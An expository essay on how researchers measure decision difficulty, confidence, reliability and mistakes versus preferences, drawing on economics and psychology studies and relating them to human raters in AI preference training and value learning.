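If a task has a correct answer, researchers can measure its difficulty by how often people get it wrong, and can sometimes predict that difficulty from the problem itself. Franco, Doroc and colleagues (2022), in *Task-independent metrics of computational hardness predict human cognitive performance*, tried this with three kinds of puzzle that are hard for computers as well as people. In the knapsack puzzle, people had 25 seconds to decide whether any combination of six items was worth at least a target amount without exceeding a weight limit. In the travelling salesperson puzzle,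 they had to decide whether a route of a given length could connect 20 cities. The third puzzle asked whether any setting of five on-off switches satisfied a list of logical conditions.

One measure of hardness, typical-case complexity, depends only on how demanding a puzzle's constraints are. If the target value is very low, almost any way of filling the knapsack meets it, and if it is very high, none does. The hardest puzzles tend to lie in between, where about half of randomly generated puzzles have a solution. People were less accurate on these puzzles in all three tasks. In the two tasks where they could choose when to answer, they also spent longer on them, but the extra time didn't make up for the difficulty.

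Typical-case complexity gives only an average for puzzles of a certain kind. To grade individual puzzles, Franco and colleagues used instance complexity, which for the knapsack is

|target value − highest value that fits| / total value of all items.

If the items in a knapsack puzzle are worth $300 in total and the best combination that fits is worth $200, a target of $120 gives a score of 0.27 and a target of $195 gives 0.02. The lower score means a harder puzzle, because people have to find nearly the best combination to be sure of the answer. This measure explained 74% of the differences in average accuracy between travelling salesperson puzzles and 47% between knapsack puzzles, but only 17% between logic puzzles. Every logic puzzle with a solution scored zero, so the measure couldn't distinguish between them.

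Both measures have practical drawbacks. Typical-case complexity depends on how researchers generate the puzzles, and real problems may not resemble random ones. To calculate instance complexity, researchers have to solve a harder version of the puzzle, although a computer can easily do that for puzzles small enough for people to attempt.

*Not so smart?* instead measured the difficulty of knapsack puzzles with Sahni-k, which is based on the simple strategy of adding items in descending order of value per unit of weight until nothing more fits. Sahni-k is the number of items that someone must choose correctly before this strategy will find the best solution. People solved about half of the puzzles, and did worse as Sahni-k rose from zero to four.

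Hardness also depends on the person. In *The neural dynamics associated with computational complexity*, people's accuracy on yes-or-no knapsack puzzles ranged from 48% to 95%. A measure based only on the puzzle can't explain those differences between people.

A bigger limitation is that most judgements of value have no known correct answer. Franco and colleagues could calculate how far a knapsack solution was from the optimum, but nobody can do this for two medical answers. Researchers can partly get around this by supplying the aim themselves, as in the horse-training experiment, or by planting a known error in one answer. These methods measure how well people pursue that aim or find that error, which may differ from how well they judge the rest of the text.

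### Payment to switch

Researchers can also let people choose an option and then ask them the smallest payment they would accept to switch to the other one. Someone who was guessing should switch for almost nothing, while someone who knows their choice is much better should demand a lot. A confidence percentage reflects only how likely the chosen option is to be better, but the payment also reflects how much better it seems.

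The main assumption is that the payment people demand for switching matches what they expect to lose by it. Economists have known since the 1980s that people often demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, so some of the payment may reflect attachment to what they already have. A confident but mistaken person will also demand a large payment. The method further assumes that a dollar is worth about the same to people throughout the range of payments, which is more plausible when the stakes are small. It would need changes to work for raters, since most of them lose nothing when the worse answer wins.

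### When the instruments disagree

Suppose two raters, Ana and Ben, compare pairs of medical answers. In 90% of pairs both answers are safe and one is better by 1 point. In the other 10%, one answer contains a dangerous error and the other is better by 20 points. The better answer is equally likely to be A or B in both kinds of pair:

| State | Probability | Better answer | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
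| Small stakes | 0.45 | A | 1 |
| Small stakes | 0.45 | B | 1 |
| Large stakes | 0.05 | A | 20 |
| Large stakes | 0.05 | B | 20 |

Ana and Ben can both tell whether a pair of answers has small or large stakes. Ana always finds the better of two safe answers, but when one answer is dangerous, she has to guess which. Ben always finds the dangerous answer, but he has to guess which of two safe answers is better.

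Ana is right in all of the small-stakes pairs and half of the large-stakes ones, or 0.90 + 0.05 = 95% of the time. Her mistakes cost 0.05 × 20 = 1.0 point per pair on average. Ben is right only 0.10 + 0.45 = 55% of the time, but his mistakes cost 0.45 × 1 = 0.45 points. If both know what they can and can't tell apart, and both care about the points, the instruments would give these results:

| Measure | Ana | Ben |
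|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 95% | 55% |
| Answers that change when a pair is repeated | 5% | 45% |
| Average payment needed to switch | 0.9 points | 2.0 points |
| Average loss from mistakes | 1.0 point | 0.45 points |

Ana's confidence and the consistency of her repeated choices both suggest that she finds the task much easier than Ben does, but his choices are worth more. Only the payment to switch ranks them by how well they do. A developer who kept the more confident or more consistent rater would keep Ana and lose Ben, the one who catches dangerous errors.

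Chambers and colleagues prove that even if two of the three measures (randomness, confidence and understanding) rank one situation above another, the third can rank them the other way round. They define understanding as the expected payoff from a choice, given what the person can tell about the options. Randomness and confidence depend on which option is better, while understanding also depends on how much better it is.

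More information can make a sensible person less confident. In one example, adapted here to money, one envelope contains $1 and the other has a 2% chance of containing $100 and is otherwise empty. Someone who can't tell the envelopes apart earns $1.50 on average and has a 50% chance of picking the one with more money. Someone who can tell them apart takes the gamble, because it is worth $2 on average, but is only 2% confident of having picked the envelope with more money.

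Ana and Ben are each consistent on the pairs where the other guesses. Chambers and colleagues usually compare randomness separately in every state, and by that stricter standard neither rater is less random. But they also construct a case in which one person is steadier in every state, more confident, and less attenuated, yet earns less. Half of the choices have stakes of 10 and half have stakes of 1. When the stakes are 1, the steadier person is right 95% of the time and the other 90%. When the stakes are 10, the steadier person is right 48% of the time and the other 49.5%. The first person still counts as steadier at these stakes because they choose the wrong option 52% of the time, which is further from an even split than the other's 50.5%. On average, the steadier person earns 2.875 and the other 2.925.

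The measures agree under certain conditions. If one person is at least as likely as another to choose correctly in every state, and the two differ in no other way, that person has both a higher expected payoff and higher average confidence. If both people are also right at least half the time in every state, that person's choices are less random too. The noisy-choice formula meets these conditions because raising β makes the better option more likely to be chosen whatever the stakes. Standard cognitive-noise models with bell-shaped errors also meet them, which helps explain why economists who use these models expect the measures to move together. Ana and Ben break the first condition because each is more likely than the other to choose correctly in some states.

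Confidence and understanding also agree when people earn a fixed reward for being right, however much better the right option is. Average confidence then equals the expected payoff, and Ana really would do better than Ben. Perception experiments usually work this way. For example, people earn the same amount for picking the longer of two lines whether it is longer by a millimetre or a centimetre. A confidence measure that works well in these experiments may therefore mislead when some mistakes are much worse than others. Randomness can disagree with understanding even when the reward is fixed.

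The payment to switch tracks understanding without either condition. When it is measured in utility, the average payment is

2 × (expected payoff − expected payoff from guessing).

A person who guesses between two options gets, on average, the midpoint of their values. If the chosen option is worth 10 points more than the other, it is worth 5 points more than guessing. The person needs a payment of 10 points to switch, which is twice the gain over guessing. Ana or Ben would lose 1.45 points on average by guessing in every pair. Ana improves on this by 0.45 points and Ben by 1.0, so their average payments are 0.9 and 2.0. Because the payoff from guessing is the same for both, ranking them by payment gives the same order as ranking them by expected payoff.

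Researchers can use this result to compare people, or ways of presenting a choice, when the options and their values are the same. They can't use it to compare different choices, because a shopper who knows that two tins are identical will switch without compensation, and so will someone who has no idea which of two medicines is safe. Chambers and colleagues also assume that people know exactly how good their information is, so an overconfident person would demand too much compensation to switch.

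The proofs show that the measures can disagree, but not how often. In practice, randomness and low confidence often go together, as in the lottery experiments. Disagreement is most dangerous when a few mistakes matter far more than the rest, as is usual in medicine and safety.

### Telling people apart

An instrument can show clearly that one kind of question is harder than another but show poorly which people find it harder. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) drew attention to this problem in psychology in *The reliability paradox*. In the Stroop task, a well-known example, people name the colour of a word's ink, and they are slower when the word "red" is in blue ink than when the word "blue" is. *Reliability and statistical power* explains that researchers can find this effect even in small groups, but that a person's score often changes a lot from one test to the next.

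The explanation lies in the formula for reliability:

reliability = variance between people / (variance between people + error variance).

Suppose conflicting words slow people by an average of 80 milliseconds. People's true scores have a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds, and measurement error has a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds. With 50 people, the average has a standard error of about 3 milliseconds, so the effect is easy to detect. But the reliability is only 100 / (100 + 400) = 0.2, which means that 80% of the variance in measured scores is error. Small differences between people make an average effect easier to detect but make individuals harder to rank. *Test-retest reliability for common tasks in vision science* describes the suggestion that common tasks may have become popular partly because people differ so little on them.

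Consistency indices also have limited test-retest reliability. *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements* (Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues, 2022) examined eight datasets with more than 1,600 participants in total. The reliability of the CCEI ranged from 0.18 to 0.63, and that of the Houtman–Maks index from 0.16 to 0.69. Reliability changed little when the tests were five months apart or when people could revise some of their choices. Most people were highly consistent, so their scores differed little. Predicting someone's next score from their last one worked worse than assuming everyone would get the average score.

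In *Influence of memory processes on choice-consistency*, the CCEI had essentially no reliability (a correlation of −0.03 between two sets of choices), even though scores varied enough between people. The CCEI depends only on a person's worst contradiction, so one slip can lower the score sharply. The Houtman–Maks index, which takes every choice into account, did better in that study, but its correlation was still only 0.30.

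Low reliability also affects how to read the supermarket study. Because of measurement error, two scores can't be expected to correlate more strongly than the square root of the product of their reliabilities. The CCEI's reliability is roughly 0.5 in experiments and may be about 0.15 in the supermarket, judging by how weakly customers' scores in different years were related. Even a perfect link between consistency in the two settings would then produce a correlation of only about 0.27. Chen and colleagues had enough people to detect that, so their result counts against a single consistency trait that governs both settings, but it doesn't rule out a weak link.

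*Clarifying the reliability paradox* points out that unreliable scores also make differences between groups look smaller. At a reliability of 0.25, the gap between specialists and residents, measured in standard deviations, would look half its true size. Better task design can improve reliability. In *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks*, researchers encouraged people to process the conflicting information in the Stroop task and similar tasks, and got reliable scores for individuals from fewer than 100 trials per task.

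The largest body of evidence concerns people's willingness to take risks. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined data on 358 measures from 579,114 people. They compared three ways of measuring risk preference:

| Type of measure | Example | Reliability | Average correlation with others of its type |
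|---|---|---|---|
| Stated attitude | "Are you generally willing to take risks?" | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Reported behaviour | Number of alcoholic drinks in the past week | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Task | Choices between lotteries | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Tasks with real or imaginary money, which economists generally favour, were by far the least reliable. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* gives common benchmarks for agreement of 0.8 between two tests with the same measure and 0.5 between different measures of the same thing. The average correlation across all pairs of measures was 0.17, and measures of different types correlated at about 0.1 or less.

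Tasks may do badly partly because they pick up people's errors as well as their preferences. *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences* (2022), a separate meta-analysis, explains that random choices often look like a taste for risk. If careful people take the safe option 70% of the time, someone who chooses by tossing a coin will take it only about 50% of the time, and so will seem to like risk more. The meta-analysis concluded that cognitive ability affects how many errors people make, but not how much risk they want to take.

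Random error doesn't seem to be the main reason measures of risk attitude disagree with one another. Bagaïni and colleagues found that differences in reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how strongly measures correlated. Whether two measures were of the same type and concerned the same area of life, such as health or investment, explained much more. A longer lottery task might therefore give a more stable score without bringing it closer to what people say about their own attitude to risk.

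## Telling a mistake apart from a preference

Suppose someone owns a ticket with a 90% chance of paying $25. It pays $22.50 on average, but the owner sells it for $18. The owner may dislike risk enough to give up $4.50 to avoid it, or may have miscalculated what the ticket was worth. A financial adviser would want to respect a dislike of risk and correct a miscalculation, but both lead to the same sale. Repeating the question may not help, because the owner could ask for $18 every time for either reason.

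### Lotteries without the risk

One approach is to remove the risk from a lottery and see whether people still undervalue it. *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) did this with sets of 100 boxes. In one set, 90 boxes held $25 and 10 held nothing. As a lottery, the set paid the contents of one box opened at random. As a "mirror", it paid the average of all 100 boxes, which is always $22.50. A mirror has no risk, so anyone who values this one at less than $22.50 is making a mistake.

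In the main experiment, 184 online participants valued 12 lotteries and the 12 matching mirrors. For most of these, they chose between each one and a series of sure sums that rose in $1 steps. The point where they switched showed how much they valued the lottery or mirror.

People valued the lotteries in the pattern that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed prospect theory to explain. They valued a 10% chance of $25 at more than its average payoff of $2.50, and a 90% chance at less than $22.50. The pattern reversed for losses. People treated a 10% chance of losing $25 as worse than a sure loss of $2.50, and a 90% chance as less bad than a sure loss of $22.50. They also showed loss aversion, accepting an even chance of winning or losing only if the possible win was about one and a half to two times the possible loss.

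The same pattern appeared in the mirrors. Errors with gains and losses were about 97% as large in mirrors as the matching deviations in lotteries, and apparent loss aversion was about 80% as strong. The mirror of an even chance of winning $14 or losing $10 pays a certain $2, so people who turned down such mirrors were refusing a sure gain. If the overall pattern came purely from attitudes to risk, everyone should show it in lotteries but not in mirrors, but only 14% of participants did.

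Mistakes in mirrors don't prove that people make the same mistakes in lotteries. Oprea's main evidence that they do is that people who showed the pattern more strongly in mirrors also showed it more strongly in lotteries, with a correlation of 0.62. Most participants (75%) also said they had used the same or mostly similar strategies for both.

Using 4 boxes instead of 100 made little difference, so hard arithmetic doesn't seem to be the cause. Oprea suggests that people avoid the effort of working out how to approach the problem and settle for a rough value. When students did the tasks for five times the usual stakes, the pattern weakened in both lotteries and mirrors, but more in mirrors. There, the errors with gains and losses fell to 82% of those in lotteries, and loss aversion fell to 54%. Oprea claims that the values people state for lotteries are an unreliable guide to their real attitudes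 to risk, not that they have no such attitudes.

### Were the participants confused?

Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu object that many participants didn't understand the experiment. Simonsohn reports on the research blog Data Colada that 75% of them made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Among the other 25%, the median participant valued mirrors correctly and valued lotteries as prospect theory predicts.

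Participants also gave answers that make no sense under any attitude to risk. About 21% valued a smaller chance of winning above a larger one, or made a similar error, compared with about 3% in earlier studies. In *New Comment on Oprea (2024)*, Sohn (2025) reports that 55% made such an error with the mirrors, valuing 90 boxes of $25 below 10 boxes of $25. The two analyses probably count errors differently. Sohn also finds that people who avoided the error valued mirrors much closer to their true worth.

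Random answers alone can produce the pattern. Suppose three people in four value a mirror correctly and the fourth picks any amount between $0 and $25, which averages $12.50. The group's average values would then be:

10% mirror: 0.75 × $2.50 + 0.25 × $12.50 = $5.00

90% mirror: 0.75 × $22.50 + 0.25 × $12.50 = $20.00

The group appears to overvalue small chances and undervalue large ones, although nobody in it has that tendency. The medians would still be $2.50 and $22.50. Carelessness can also explain the correlation between answers in the lottery and mirror tasks, because someone who answers carelessly in one is likely to do so in the other, as George Wu (2025) argues in *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper*.

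In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) responds that the result depends on using the median. Among participants with no comprehension errors, average values for mirrors still followed the pattern, as did about 75% of the individual deviations. The correlation between lotteries and mirrors also remained. Oprea adds that the questions were meant to teach participants the rules. Participants had to correct each mistake before continuing, and the share who made an error on a mirror question fell by more than half between the first question and the last.

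Oprea's figures show that the errors were mostly in one direction, but they don't rule out random answers. A random value between $0 and $25 for the 10% mirror would be too high 90% of the time, because 90% of that range is above $2.50. Some answers were careless even among participants without comprehension errors, 12.4% of whom made the kind of senseless comparison that Simonsohn counted.

Oprea considers careless answers part of the finding, because people take shortcuts when a value is hard to work out. Simonsohn calls them measurement error and blames a confusing experiment. On either account, if many people answer carelessly, the average value they give a lottery is a poor measure of their taste for risk. They still disagree about how common carelessness was in the earlier experiments that supported prospect theory, though it seems to have been much rarer there, given the 3% figure.

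Simple choices between two options are a better test, because random answers push the results towards 50% instead of creating the pattern. Data Colada describes such an experiment by George Wu. People took more risks with unlikely gains than with likely ones when the options were lotteries, but not when they were mirrors. However, Oprea cites a study by Ferdinand Vieider in which choices between mirrors were nearly identical to choices between lotteries.

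Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepts that the pattern can appear in riskless payments but argues that this supports prospect theory as a description of behaviour. Kahneman and Tversky never presented the pattern as rational, and wrote that it must lead to "normatively unacceptable consequences". They also attributed it to general features of perception, such as how people judge brightness or temperature against what they are used to.

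Part of this dispute is about the word "preference". Economists often use it for whatever a person chooses, while Oprea uses it for the ranking that reflects the person's own welfare. A choice that shows a preference in the first sense can still be a mistake in the second. Wakker agrees that the pattern is a poor guide to welfare. In earlier work, he, Han Bleichrodt and José Luis Pinto used prospect theory to estimate such distortions and remove them from people's answers.

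### Improvable choices

In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) offer a more precise way to ask whether a choice reflects what someone wants. They call a choice improvable if a planner with the same information and aims, but a perfect ability to find the best option, would choose differently. They avoid the word "mistake" because a shortcut can be sensible for the person who takes it. The physician who skims two answers to save time may be right to do so, even though a planner who could read them without effort would do better.

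They describe a perfect decision as choosing the option x from a set X that gives the highest value of

u(F(x)).

Here F(x) is the chance of each possible outcome if the person chooses x, given what they know, and u ranks those prospects by the person's own aims. A decision can fail in three ways:

- **Misunderstanding the options.** The person overlooks some of the options in X or is wrong about F, for example by reading an 80% chance as 50%.
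- **Misjudging one's aims.** The person applies some other ranking, v, instead of u.
- **Failing to optimise.** The person understands the options and their own aims but doesn't find or choose the best option.

Bernheim and colleagues doubt that anyone could prove the second kind of failure. Suppose a critic says that people who drink a lot of sugary drinks care too little about their health. The critic could show that these people don't know the risks or haven't thought about them, but then the problem is a misunderstanding. If they know all the consequences and still think the drinks are worth it, no further fact shows that they have the wrong aims. Their choices can't show this either, because different combinations of aims and errors can produce the same choices.

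People do fail to optimise, but the failure is often hard to see. Someone who dislikes risk may find it tiring to work out how much a small gamble bothers them, and so take the option that pays more on average. They would pass any test of whether they understood the gamble, and would look as if they didn't mind risk.

A planner who wants to learn people's aims from their choices needs a way to exclude improvable choices. Missing some of them does limited harm if other tests can catch them. Bernheim and colleagues consider it worse to label a choice improvable when it isn't, because the planner may then overrule what the person wants.

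### Three methods that disagree

Bernheim and colleagues tested three ways of finding improvable choices in seven experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. In the main experiment, 999 people chose between options such as a sure $23 and an 80% chance of $30, which pays $24 on average. The sure sum was $1 below the lottery's average payoff in half of the tasks and $1 above it in the other half, so someone indifferent to risk would take the sure sum half the time.

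Other tasks multiplied both chances by 0.2, which turned the example into a 20% chance of $23 against a 16% chance of $30. Under the standard theory of rational choice, people should make the same choice in both versions. But they usually pick the safer option less often in the second version, a pattern economists call the common ratio effect.

Each lottery task also had a riskless version with a right answer. People still saw bags of coloured tickets, but every ticket in a bag paid the same amount, which they had to calculate. For example, they might choose between $23 and 0.8 × $30, which equals $24.

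To check understanding, the researchers had people fill in a table of the chance and value of each ticket. To measure confidence, they asked people how confident they felt about each choice on a scale from 0 to 100. To match patterns, as Oprea had done, they looked for errors in the riskless tasks that resembled people's choices between lotteries. The three methods gave different verdicts on people's caution:

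| Method | How often people took the sure option | What the method implies |
|---|---|---|
| Checking understanding | 75% with a correct table, 67% with an incorrect one | Misunderstanding doesn't explain caution |
| Asking for confidence | 78% at a confidence of 50 or more, 43% below 50 | A lack of caution is improvable |
| Matching patterns | 76% with lotteries, 64% in the matching riskless tasks | Caution is improvable |

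The methods' results conflicted in the same way for the common ratio effect. The effect was stronger among people who understood the task and those who felt confident, but it also appeared in the riskless tasks, where it could only be an error.

### What a check of understanding can miss

The riskless tasks show how well a check of understanding works, because the researchers knew which choices were wrong. When people filled in the table before choosing, they picked the larger payment 97% of the time if they had filled it in correctly and 65% if they hadn't. The check is therefore informative, but about a quarter of the wrong choices came from people with a correct table, who only had to pick the larger of two amounts they had already written down.

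Some people may not have trusted their own arithmetic. When only one option needed a calculation, people who had a correct table but chose wrongly picked the option that didn't need one 68% of the time. In a later experiment with 375 people, the researchers varied which option needed the calculation. When the second option paid more, people chose it 93% of the time if only the first needed a calculation, but 84% of the time if only the second did. The experiment showed little sign of this effect when the first option paid more. The result resembles the caution that de Clippel and colleagues found with complex bets.

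The check probably misses more in lotteries, which leave more room for error. In 6% of 1,614 cases, people contradicted themselves by choosing the lottery over a larger sure sum but rejecting it for a smaller one. Only a quarter of these cases involved an incorrect table. Some of the rest may come from people who liked the two options about equally.

Asking more questions wouldn't fully solve the problem, because people care about different facts. Someone who judges a lottery by its average payoff needs to know the average, but someone who judges it only by its worst outcome doesn't. A researcher who tested everyone on the average would wrongly fail the second person.

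If someone misunderstands a fact that matters to their decision, a researcher can reasonably set the choice aside, even if it happens to be the right one. Passing a comprehension check rules out only the misunderstandings the researcher thought to ask about.

### What people mean by low confidence

Bernheim and colleagues asked 600 other people why they weren't completely confident. Participants rated eight possible reasons, each illustrated by a story about a man called Chris choosing between two social events. Four reasons suggest that the person thinks the choice could be improved: they didn't fully understand the options, may have applied their own criteria wrongly, hadn't thought enough about what they wanted, or had used a shortcut. The other four, which don't suggest this, are that the person sees more than one reasonable way to weigh the outcomes, is unsure how they will feel afterwards,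 has picked an option that could turn out badly, or likes both options about equally.

For lotteries, one of the first four reasons received the top rating in only 22% of cases, and one of the other four did in 87%. (The figures add up to more than 100% because of ties.) The riskiness of the chosen option was by itself a top reason in half of the cases. This helps explain why cautious choices looked wise when judged by confidence, since people who take a gamble have an obvious reason to worry about the result. Chambers and colleagues describe a similar theoretical problem, in which someone who sensibly takes a long shot is almost certain that the other option will pay more.

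In riskless tasks, reasons implying that the choice could be improved ranked first in 52% of cases. The same confidence score can therefore mean different things in different tasks. Wording the question more precisely helped only a little. When another 349 people answered Enke and colleagues' question about how certain they were that they had made their best decision, these reasons ranked first in 38% of lottery cases.

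Enke and Graeber (2026), in *A Note on "When Are Decisions Improvable?"*, point out that people who mention risk may still have understood the question. The uncertain outcome may have made the choice hard, so that they really doubt they made their best decision. But if risk mainly made the choice hard, people who took the sure sum should mention it about as often as those who took the lottery. Bernheim and colleagues estimate that people gave risk as a main reason for their doubt in 50% of choices of the lottery and 26% of choices of the sure sum. Many people therefore seem to have been unsure about the outcome rather than their decision, though the 26% leaves room for Enke and Graeber's explanation.

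The link between uncertainty and attenuation can hold even if some uncertain choices aren't mistakes, so these results don't overturn it. But they suggest that the link depends on the task. In the riskless tasks, less confident people responded more weakly to changes in the numbers, as attenuation predicts, but in the lottery tasks they responded more strongly.

A low confidence score is a good reason to ask a person what they are unsure about. If they say they didn't understand the options, a researcher can reasonably set the choice aside. If they say both options seemed equally good, there may be nothing to improve. High confidence doesn't show that a choice was sound, because people are often confident about things they have misunderstood.

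### When two tasks produce the same pattern

People may choose similarly in a lottery task and a riskless task because they make the same error in both. But they may also mistake the riskless task for a lottery and apply their ordinary attitude to risk to it. Their lottery choices could then accurately reflect their preferences.

In the main experiment, people who filled in the table before choosing described a riskless task as risky 12% of the time. In those cases, they took the apparently safe option 71% of the time, and the common ratio effect was 23 percentage points. When they did not describe a riskless task as risky, the figures were 53% and 4 points, close to the 50% and zero expected from people who choose correctly.

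The researchers also ran an experiment with 1,200 people that followed Oprea's format more closely. A lottery paid the amount on one ticket, while a riskless task paid the total on all the tickets divided by 100. Half the participants saw a prominent reminder that the riskless task involved no risk. In the first block of tasks, those who saw it took the apparently safe option 53% of the time, compared with 60% for those who didn't. They still chose the smaller payment in 27% of riskless tasks, so the reminder didn't make the problems easy. But their errors no longer looked much like caution, while both groups remained cautious with lotteries.

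Oprea's explanation of the comprehension errors is that they come from people who put in little effort and take the same shortcuts everywhere. If so, people without errors should also be less cautious with lotteries. In this experiment they were slightly more cautious, taking the sure sum 81% of the time compared with 75% for everyone else. Oprea's original data showed the opposite: people with more comprehension errors deviated more from the average payoff in both lotteries and mirrors. One possible reason for the difference is that Oprea's participants stated values, which carelessness can push towards the pattern, while participants in this experiment chose between two options.

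People also seem to approach the two kinds of task differently. In another experiment, 82% said they had calculated in the riskless tasks, but only 48% said so for the lotteries. Those who calculated in the riskless tasks chose the apparently safe option 55% of the time there, but chose the sure sum 78% of the time in the lotteries. In the main experiment, calculation errors didn't favour the safe option, so bad arithmetic is unlikely to be the common cause.

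Some of the remaining similarity may come from people who distrust their calculations, or who knowingly treat a riskless task like a lottery to save effort. Neither explanation would mean that their lottery choices could be improved. Bernheim and colleagues found no good evidence for explanations that would mean this, such as people taking the same shortcuts in both tasks. This weakens the case that caution with small bets is a mistake, but doesn't prove that it is a preference, since people could make errors in lotteries that don't arise in riskless tasks.

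A matching pattern is therefore a reason to investigate further. A researcher has to check that people understood the task that has a right answer, see whether the pattern persists among those who did, and then find evidence that the same process causes it in both tasks. AI developers would face the same difficulty in finding out whether raters' preference for longer answers is a mistake. They could ask raters to pick the answer with fewer factual errors, and might find that raters often pick the longer one even when it has more errors. But some raters may have ignored the instruction and picked the answer they liked better, as they do in their usual work. The developers would need to ask raters what they thought the task was before treating the preference for length as a mistake.

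## Whether a person's limits are part of their values

Better experiments can show that a rater misread an answer or misunderstood the task. But even if researchers knew what a person would do in every situation, they would still have to decide which parts of that behaviour reflect what the person cares about and which are failures to achieve it.

### One behaviour, many possible values

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't settle this. They divide a person into two parts. The reward function, R, scores outcomes by how much the person values them. The planner, p, turns those scores into actions, and includes all of the person's skill, biases and lapses. Together they produce the policy, π, a complete list of what the person does in each situation:

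p(R) = π.

An observer who knows a person's behaviour, π, has to infer the planner p and the reward function R that produced it. But any reward function is compatible with π, because the planner could ignore the reward function and always output π. A physician's ratings are therefore consistent with valuing accuracy, valuing long answers, or having no values at all.

That planner may look like a cheat, but a less peculiar one causes the same problem. Suppose a physician always picks the more accurate of two answers. She may value accuracy and choose what she values most, or value inaccuracy and choose what she values least:

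| | Value of the accurate answer | Value of the inaccurate answer | Rule | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 1 | 0 | Pick the higher value | Accurate answer |
| Minimiser | −1 | 0 | Pick the lower value | Accurate answer |

The two reversals cancel out in every situation, so watching her for longer doesn't help. An AI that accepted the second explanation and tried to give her what she values would give her inaccurate answers.

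The noisy-choice formula has the same ambiguity. If β is 1 and answer A is worth one point more than B, a rater picks A 73% of the time. If β is −1 and A is worth one point less, she also picks A 73% of the time. Developers avoid the problem in preference training by setting β to 1. They thereby assume that people tend to choose what they value, instead of learning it from the ratings.

Scientists often choose the simplest explanation that fits the data, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function. The minimiser's program is the maximiser's with two minus signs added, so the two are nearly the same length. Another very short program describes a perfectly rational person whose only value is doing exactly what they do, which would mean that a rater who overlooks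 a dangerous error wanted to overlook it.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than these absurd ones, because it has to include the details of each bias, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This part of the argument is weaker, because the sensible explanation could be both complex and the shortest way to generate the behaviour, in which case the absurd ones would be no simpler. The result about opposite values holds without the conjecture, since it only requires a programming language in which a minus sign takes little space.

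### Assumptions that break the tie

Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, warns against taking the result as a reason to doubt that anyone can know what people want. People judge each other's aims all the time and often agree. To do so, they must share what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, beliefs about values or rationality that nobody can deduce from behaviour alone.

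One such assumption is that people are fully rational. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) explains that, under this assumption, an AI can work out a person's reward function if it can also choose which tasks to give them. But this treats every oversight as something the person wanted. A more modest approach is to label a few examples, such as "being swayed by an irrelevant number is a bias". Armstrong hopes that a few labels would help an AI make sense of everything people have written about preferences and errors, including psychology papers and novels.

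The labels might not be enough, because some biases closely resemble tastes. Someone who pays more for chocolate after seeing a high number behaves much like someone who pays more when hungry. In both cases the amount they will pay depends on circumstances, but we call the first a bias and the second a preference. An AI could read that psychologists consider the first a bias and still need a reason to accept their judgment.

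In a comment on Armstrong's essay, Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. For example, people give less weight to the future in their actions than in their stated preferences. If we assume that their values are the same in both cases, the gap must come from bias in at least one of them. Under that assumption, the comparison could reduce the number of labels needed.

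Looking at how someone reaches a decision can also help us work out what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who holds a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Her opponent, Bob, bets confidently, and she matches his bet. She may want to win money and think the odds favor her, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think his confidence means he has the better hand. If we could see that she calculated the odds and ignored Bob's manner, we would conclude that she wanted the money. But we would first have to know which processes in her brain represent the odds and which represent Bob.

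Measured limits can rule out some planners. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose starting from the assumption that people make sensible use of limited time and memory, which they say may avoid the ambiguity. Suppose a rater spends one minute on two 600-word answers. At the reading speeds given earlier, they can read at most about 540 of the 1,200 words, so their failure to react to a dangerous error in the last paragraph is poor evidence that they don't mind such errors. *ResponseRank* describes theoretical work showing that response times let researchers infer preferences with weaker assumptions about noise.

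But measuring limits can't distinguish the maximiser from the minimiser, because both could read at the same speed and slow down on the same close calls. We still have to assume that people are generally trying to get what they value. That is very plausible, and if we assume it, measured limits can help explain where people fall short.

Even then, it may be unclear whether a limit distorts a person's values or changes them. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes a simple machine that keeps pressing one button until an outsider presses a switch, then keeps pressing a different button. The switch might override what the machine wants, free it to do what it wanted all along, or change what it wants. Knowing the machine's entire program isn't enough to tell which of these happened. The same question arises when a rater prefers thorough answers in the morning but short ones by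 evening, when they are tired.

### What people would want with fewer limits

Many philosophers hold that a person's values are what they would endorse with more time, knowledge and mental capacity. In an example by Bernard Williams, someone wants to drink what they believe is a glass of gin, but the glass contains petrol. It seems wrong to say that drinking it would serve their values. On this view, a tired rater's real values are those they would express after rest and careful thought.

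In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the idea to humanity and called it coherent extrapolated volition. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) quotes his description of it as what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster" and were more the people we wished we were. It includes only the wishes on which this process converges.

Small improvements of this kind are easy to defend. The physician who never reached the bone scans in answer B would presumably want to know about them. Larger improvements are harder to defend because the result may depend on the order of the steps. A person who spends ten years in a monastery and then ten in business could end up with different values from someone who does the reverse. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study in which Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people which of several choices between gambles were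 rational. People disagreed, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. If arguments can change people's standards of rationality, the order in which people hear those arguments may matter too.

Letting people choose their own route doesn't solve this, because they may be undecided or choose one they would later regret. We also can't rely on the improved person's approval, since an indoctrinated person may also approve of how they got there.

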